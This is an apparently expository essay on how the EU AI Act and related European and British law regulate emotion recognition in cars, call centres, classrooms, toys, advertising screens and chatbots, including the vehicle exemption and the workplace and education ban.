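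Minty also thought carmakers could easily use their own insurance companies to price policies based on the data their cars collect. Even a list of destinations could be revealing, because frequent trips to a pharmacy might interest a health insurer.

Companies can make some of these inferences without pointing a sensor at the driver. Morrison noted that a company could label someone aggressive for revving the engine hard on a flat road with little traffic. Randy Soper, a data scientist, made a similar point about combining location with the vehicle's movements. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act would not have covered this practice, because it defined an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. A car's movements are not biometric data under that definition, even if an insurer uses them to draw the same conclusion it would draw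 from camera footage.

### What high-risk status would demand

The best reason to impose high-risk duties on emotion sensing in cars is the secrecy around it. Article 10 of the draft EU AI Act would have made developers document where their training data came from, how they labelled it, what they assumed and what was missing. The data would have had to be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors, and to suit the place and setting where people would use the system. Companies that broke these rules would have risked fines of up to €30 million or 6% of turnover.

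These duties would be useful for a drowsiness detector but much harder to meet for an emotion detector, because nobody can make labels "free of errors" when people permanently disagree about what an expression means. Representative data matter in both cases. Doerfler and Stark warn that emotion recognition works less well on people with darker skin, which could be disastrous in a system that makes instant decisions about a driver.

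Article 13 required developers to explain what a system could do, where it failed and how well it worked on the people it would monitor. Article 14 required that someone be able to notice a malfunction, ignore the output or stop the system. This is awkward in a car because the obvious person to oversee the monitor is the driver, who is a poor judge of whether to override a drowsiness warning when falling asleep.

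The draft AI Act required companies to tell people when they were interacting with AI, unless this was obvious. A driver may see a camera without realising that it reads emotions, and the best way to find out whether drivers understand this is to test the design with people in cars. Interface designers would also have to decide whether to explain it on the screen, in a spoken message or in the manual, and when a warning would do more harm than good. McStay and Urquhart argue that lawyers can't settle such questions alone. Their argument is convincing whichever law imposes the duty.

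The draft had a gap that better design could not fill. Article 13 was meant to help "users" understand a system, but the draft's definition of a user excluded anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A parent driving children to school would therefore not count as a user, although a taxi firm would.

### Does the cabin identify the driver?

One of the study's two arguments for high-risk status is about identification, since the draft listed remote biometric identification as a high-risk use. McStay and Urquhart point out that a car may hold registration details, a connection to someone's phone and readings from the steering wheel, which together could single out the driver. They had made the same argument in 2019 about emotion sensing that uses context.

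That is plausible, and it matters under the GDPR. But the draft defined remote biometric identification much more narrowly, as identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, when the system's user could not know beforehand whether the person would be there. A phone connection is not biometric data, a driver sits very close to the camera, and the person in a private car is usually its owner, whose presence is expected. A hire company that matched drivers' faces to a customer database would come closer to the definition, though it too would normally expect the person who had booked. The argument shows that cabin data are often personal data, but not that most cabin systems would have been high-risk.

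The draft AI Act defined biometric data as narrowly as the GDPR does, so a company could have argued that its camera detected smiles without identifying anyone and was therefore not an emotion recognition system. Evidence that cabin data single people out could have been more useful as a reply to this argument.

### The exemption for vehicles

The other argument relies on the draft's rule that an AI system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that needed an independent assessment before sale. McStay and Urquhart conclude that a drowsiness or distraction warning is a safety component because a driver may crash if it fails. The same is true of a system that assesses whether a driver can take back control. The argument is weaker for a system that reads a passenger's mood to choose a song.

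Under Article 2(2) of the European Commission's draft AI Act, "only Article 84 of this Regulation shall apply" to high-risk safety components covered by any of eight listed laws, including the Vehicle Safety Regulation. Article 84 dealt with later reviews of the Act. A system in a car could therefore be high-risk without having to meet any of the requirements on training data, transparency or oversight. The study cites Article 2 to show that the Act would apply to companies outside Europe, but does not discuss Article 2(2).

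The adopted Act keeps the exemption in a different form. In the European Union's 2024 text, the only provisions that fully apply to such systems are the rule that classifies them as high-risk, a set of amendments to other laws and an article on reviews. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, adding provisions on testing but keeping the main exemption. Its preamble says that these systems are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act, and that the laws for each sector will include corresponding requirements "in due course".

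For cars, that promise is only partly binding. In the European Commission's text of *Article 109*, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account, a weaker duty than meeting them, when it writes certain rules under Article 11 of the Vehicle Safety Regulation. Article 11 deals with automated vehicles, including systems that check whether a driver is able to take over, so it covers the situation that worried Burnett. But the Commission based its drowsiness rules on Articles 4 and 6, which Article 109 does not mention.

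Urquhart and McStay returned to the subject in a handbook chapter, *Regulating Emotional Artificial Intelligence in Cars* (2024). According to its published summary, the AI Act and the Vehicle Safety Regulation are driving the design of safer and more private systems. The summary mentions neither the exemption nor biometric identification, and it still calls the Act "proposed", although the Act had entered into force four months before the chapter appeared online.

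This doesn't make Urquhart and McStay's case for the duties wrong, but it does mean that people who want carmakers to document their training data, or to test whether drivers understand the sensors, should focus mainly on vehicle law.

The exemption covers only systems that are high-risk because they are safety components, but the adopted Act separately lists emotion recognition as high-risk. Oddly, this means a system that reads a driver's mood to choose music may have to meet the Act's requirements directly from December 2027, while one that reads anger to prevent crashes may not. Under the 2026 amendments, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and the system's provider determines that purpose. Companies already use safety to justify emotion tracking, and the exemption gives them another reason to do so.

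## How far does the EU AI Act answer their concerns?

Outside vehicles, the AI Act became much stricter about emotion recognition between the European Commission's 2021 draft and the text the EU adopted in 2024. The draft treated some uses as high-risk, including some by police. Urquhart and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that it also treated AI that monitors workers' performance as high-risk. For most other emotion recognition, the draft only required operators to tell people about it.

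The EU's data protection authorities wanted much stricter rules. In a 2021 joint opinion, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, they called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended banning it except for well-specified uses in health or research.

Urquhart, McStay and their colleagues took positions somewhere in between. The 2022 paper on work reports the authorities' proposal without endorsing it. McStay and Urquhart wanted high-risk duties to apply to emotional AI in cars, and *On manipulation by emotional AI* recommends precaution where companies covertly exploit people's weaknesses. These positions depend on how the technology is used, whereas the authorities objected to nearly every use.

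In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put emotion recognition on the high-risk list and to ban it at work and in education, and the adopted Act does both.

### What counts as emotion recognition

The adopted text, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, still ties emotion recognition to biometric data but defines that data more broadly than the draft did. Measurements of a face, voice or body no longer have to allow unique identification to count as biometric data, which closes a loophole in the draft. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of official examples, lists software that judges a caller's mood by voice, whether or not the company intends to identify the caller.

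This largely addresses McStay's concern about systems that read emotion without identifying people. But biometric data must still be personal data, and a developer may argue that a measurement it deletes immediately was never personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum also points to a recital in the Act's preamble that ties the meaning of biometric data to the GDPR's narrower definition. The European Commission prefers the broader definition in its February 2025 guidelines. That is sensible, since the narrower one would leave the ban covering little, but the guidelines do not bind courts.

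Under the Act, pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, and detecting an obvious expression or gesture is not in itself emotion recognition. A broadcaster can use software to count how often its presenters smile, but software that infers they are happy is covered. The rules therefore begin to apply when software infers an emotion from an expression, which is the step where McStay located the scientific error.

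The Act's preamble accepts much of the scientific criticism, citing limited reliability and the way expressions of emotion vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person. Those doubts would apply wherever the technology is used, yet the ban covers only work and education. The Commission explains this by the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students. That imbalance is a better reason for a ban than inaccuracy, because it would remain even if the sensors improved. It is also close to what worried the focus groups.

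### What applies in December 2026

The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's introduction to its series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have also had to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires them to do so clearly and no later than the first exposure. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, they need not explain the system's purpose, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

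Emotion recognition that is not banned is high-risk, but the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 until the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national arrangements were late. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. For another year, then, most emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools will require little more than a notice in addition to the GDPR's requirements, which is roughly what the 2021 draft would have required permanently.

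### The call centre

The AffecTech system the focus groups discussed would be illegal in an EU call centre. The Commission's guidelines give almost the same case as an example of a banned use. The ban also protects job applicants, contractors, trainees and volunteers, wherever they work.

The guidelines allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for personal training if the results never reach human resources staff and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. This is very close to the "no detriment policy" that one participant, Tom, had asked for. The permission may not last, however, because the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, and a court could decide that training is neither. The conditions would also be hard to enforce, since the employer who must not use the results runs the system.

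The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the Commission reads the two written exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and monitoring staff for stress or burnout does not qualify. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing fraud or theft. An employer therefore can't justify constant monitoring as concern for employees' wellbeing. This matters because of what the disabled participants said about how such monitoring affects people with anxiety.

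Customers get less protection. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, published by Wolters Kluwer, notes that the ban does not stop a call centre from monitoring its callers' emotions. A manager could therefore get round the ban by ranking staff according to how angry their callers sound. The system would infer only the customers' emotions, but the results would be used against employees. The ban does not obviously cover this, although the separate high-risk category for monitoring workers should.

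### The classroom camera

Schools may not use a camera to infer whether students are interested or paying attention. The ban applies to public and private institutions at every level, and it covers online teaching and admissions. Whether software is banned depends partly on its purpose. A university can track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but it can't use the same software to detect anxiety. Students can choose to use a language app that reads emotions, but a school can't require it.

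The Commission's examples count detecting a student's drifting attention as emotion recognition, though attention is an odd thing to call an emotion. They exclude detecting a driver's loss of focus through drowsiness, which they treat as a physical state, even though the camera may be measuring eyelids and gaze in both cases. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that expressions of pain or fatigue can look like emotions, and that telling them apart would take more than biometric data. A supplier of classroom cameras could exploit this by claiming to measure only tiredness.

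### The emotoy

A toy that infers a child's mood from their voice or face would be high-risk, even if the results stayed within the family. The Commission treats a smartwatch that monitors its owner's mood as high-risk even if nobody else sees the readings. If a school used the toy, the ban would probably apply instead.

The duty to inform people fits toys badly. It falls on "deployers", the adopted Act's name for users, a term that still excludes parents. The duty therefore applies only if the toy company counts as a deployer, perhaps because it analyses the child's voice on its own servers. The law firm William Fry suggests that a video game that tracks emotion could show a notice before play begins, and that the notice should be especially prominent if children are involved.

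Even a notice like that would reach the family only after they had bought the toy, unlike the label on the box that McStay and Rosner proposed. The GDPR requires companies to explain why they collect personal data, but the explanation can be in a privacy policy that few parents will read before paying.

### The advertising screen

Under the AI Act, an advertiser can read the emotions of people on a station platform as long as it tells them and complies with the GDPR. The Act gives passers-by no right to refuse. But it generally bans emotion recognition in the workplace, and the platform is a workplace for railway staff. The Commission's guidelines let a supermarket use cameras to detect suspicious customers if it ensures that the cameras do not track employees. By the same reasoning, an advertising screen that can't distinguish staff from commuters might break the ban.

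The Act partly answers McStay's worry about groups. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include cameras that gauge the mood of a concert audience, because they do so by screening the emotions of individuals. A microphone that measured only the overall noise would probably not count as high-risk.

The exception for obvious expressions may be more useful to advertisers. A screen could count frowns and change the advert after three, without labelling anyone unhappy. A regulator could reply that changing an advert because people frown at it amounts to inferring that they dislike it. That seems right, but the advertiser could still argue that the screen only detects frowns.

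### Emotion in words

The largest gap in the definition is that it leaves out text. The Commission's guidelines count the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric data, but not what they write, even when software infers emotion from it. A call centre could therefore avoid the ban by analysing transcripts instead of voices. If it used the results to evaluate staff, the high-risk rules on monitoring workers should still apply from December 2027.

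This gap matters a great deal on social media and in chatbots, where people often put their feelings into words. The Act's rules on manipulation help because they apply to any kind of AI. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company can break these rules if distorting behaviour is either the system's objective or its effect, which resembles a change the European Parliament sought in 2023.

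These bans roughly match the two kinds of manipulation in Bakir, Laffer, McStay and colleagues' paper, but they are not precautionary. Researchers have not established how far emotion profiling manipulates people, so a regulator would struggle to prove that it had distorted a decision and was likely to cause significant harm. The bans would easily cover a toy that persuaded a child to do something dangerous, but probably not one that detected a child struggling to read and sold the parents a workbook, which is what Ron objected to.

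The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, comes closer to what the paper recommends. It forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users. The largest platforms must also assess the risks from their recommendation and advertising systems, whether or not anyone has proved harm. Platforms may not target children with adverts based on profiling. For adults, the ban covers only profiling that uses special category data, which does not include emotion as such. The law does not cover a toy or a station screen, because neither is an online platform.

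### Rights at work

Urquhart, Laffer and Miranda did not expect the AI Act to protect workers by itself. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis to process data about staff. Consent rarely qualifies, because workers can't freely refuse. Employers more often claim that the employment contract makes the processing necessary, or rely on their own legitimate interests, which they must balance against the workers' interests. European human rights law also recognises that people can reasonably expect some privacy at work.

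Their paper expresses some confidence in data protection impact assessments, which require an employer to examine the risks of high-risk processing before it starts. A system like AffecTech's would probably need one. The employer must write down its reasons, which is useful to a regulator later, but the employer still carries out the assessment itself.

Existing privacy law can restrict emotion recognition even though it doesn't mention emotion. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded voices, and ordered the bank to stop. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, without explicitly classifying them as biometric. The authority also wanted the bank to weigh employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position.

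Another complaint in the 2022 paper was that the draft Act gave individuals no direct rights. The adopted version adds two: a right to complain to a market surveillance authority and a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, both listed in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Employers will also have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but none of these provisions lets a worker refuse the monitoring.

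Couriers, drivers and others who get work through apps have stronger protection. The 2022 paper welcomed a proposed directive that would stop platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state. The EU adopted it in 2024 as the Platform Work Directive. Article 7 forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this covers a courier's messages as well as their voice, and it has no exception for safety. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

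Urquhart and his colleagues thought the same approach would benefit call-centre staff. It still would, because the AI Act's ban does not stop an employer from searching staff emails for signs of frustration.

### Britain

The project collected people's opinions in Britain, where the EU's rules do not protect them from a British employer using a British system. Bakir, Laffer, McStay and colleagues noted in 2024 that the UK had no law explicitly addressing emotion recognition. In its 2023 white paper, the government left existing regulators to decide which uses of AI were risky.

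One of them, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, had already warned in 2022 against high-risk emotional AI because of problems with accuracy, fairness and discrimination. According to the 2024 paper, it drew on the Emotional AI Lab's work when it recognised, as McStay and Urquhart had argued, that systems which don't identify people may fall outside data protection law. But the warning created no new duties, and the regulator can do little about systems outside that law.

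Later British policy has dealt with particular uses. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a legal framework for police facial recognition that might also cover software which infers emotions. The plan to ban romantic companion chatbots for under-18s followed in June 2026.

### Standards for empathy

McStay has also made a case for technical standards, though this is not necessarily Urquhart's view. McStay's 2025 paper *Soft law for unintentional empathy* argues that the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition reflects criticism of systems that label emotions. Newer systems may not need labels. A chatbot trained on human conversation can respond gently to someone who sounds upset without classifying that person as sad. The paper suggests that standards could complement the law by giving developers detailed guidance on such cases.

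The standards come from the IEEE, an international engineering body. IEEE 7014-2024 sets out ethical practices for systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotional and cognitive states, so it covers systems that work from text. Some of the experts McStay and Urquhart interviewed about cars were helping to write it. McStay chaired the development of the later standard, IEEE 7014.1-2026, which applies the same thinking to general-purpose AI that acts as a partner or assistant.

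This focus on general-purpose AI fits McStay's objection to the British plan for romantic chatbots, since most of the teenagers in the Bangor survey used ChatGPT. The AI Act's emotion rules would not cover most of those conversations either, because a typed conversation about someone's feelings does not count as emotion recognition. The Act does require a provider to make clear that a chatbot is AI, unless this is obvious.

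These standards are weak because companies can ignore them. A developer that follows the EU's own harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements for high-risk AI that those standards cover, but following an IEEE standard does not create that presumption. The IEEE standards will help developers who already want to behave well, but a company that makes money from lonely users has little reason to adopt them unless a customer or regulator insists.

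### Should the ban go further?

Like the data protection authorities, digital rights groups including Access Now and European Digital Rights wanted a wider ban, and they campaigned for one while the Act was still a draft. By contrast, an opinion article on the Genetic Literacy Project's page *EU poised to crack down on AI ‘emotion recognition’ capability, fearing abuse* (2023) calls most criticism of the technology misguided and says that it overlooks potential benefits.

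The Commission's guidelines mention some of those benefits, such as detecting depression and preventing suicide. But the authorities' proposal would have allowed health uses anyway, so these benefits are a poor argument against it. The two sides disagree about uses in commerce and security. In commerce, the case for a total ban is mixed, because someone can stop playing a game that tracks their frustration, but a commuter can't easily avoid a screen on a station platform.

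The case is much stronger for policing. The Act allows high-risk systems, and the Commission's examples of these include police body cameras that look for an "aggressive posture" and infer anger. The duty to inform people does not apply where the law permits emotion recognition for detecting or investigating crime. A person facing a police officer can't walk away, and might never learn that software had judged them angry. If an imbalance of power justifies banning emotion recognition in an office, it is hard to see why it wouldn't justify a ban in policing.
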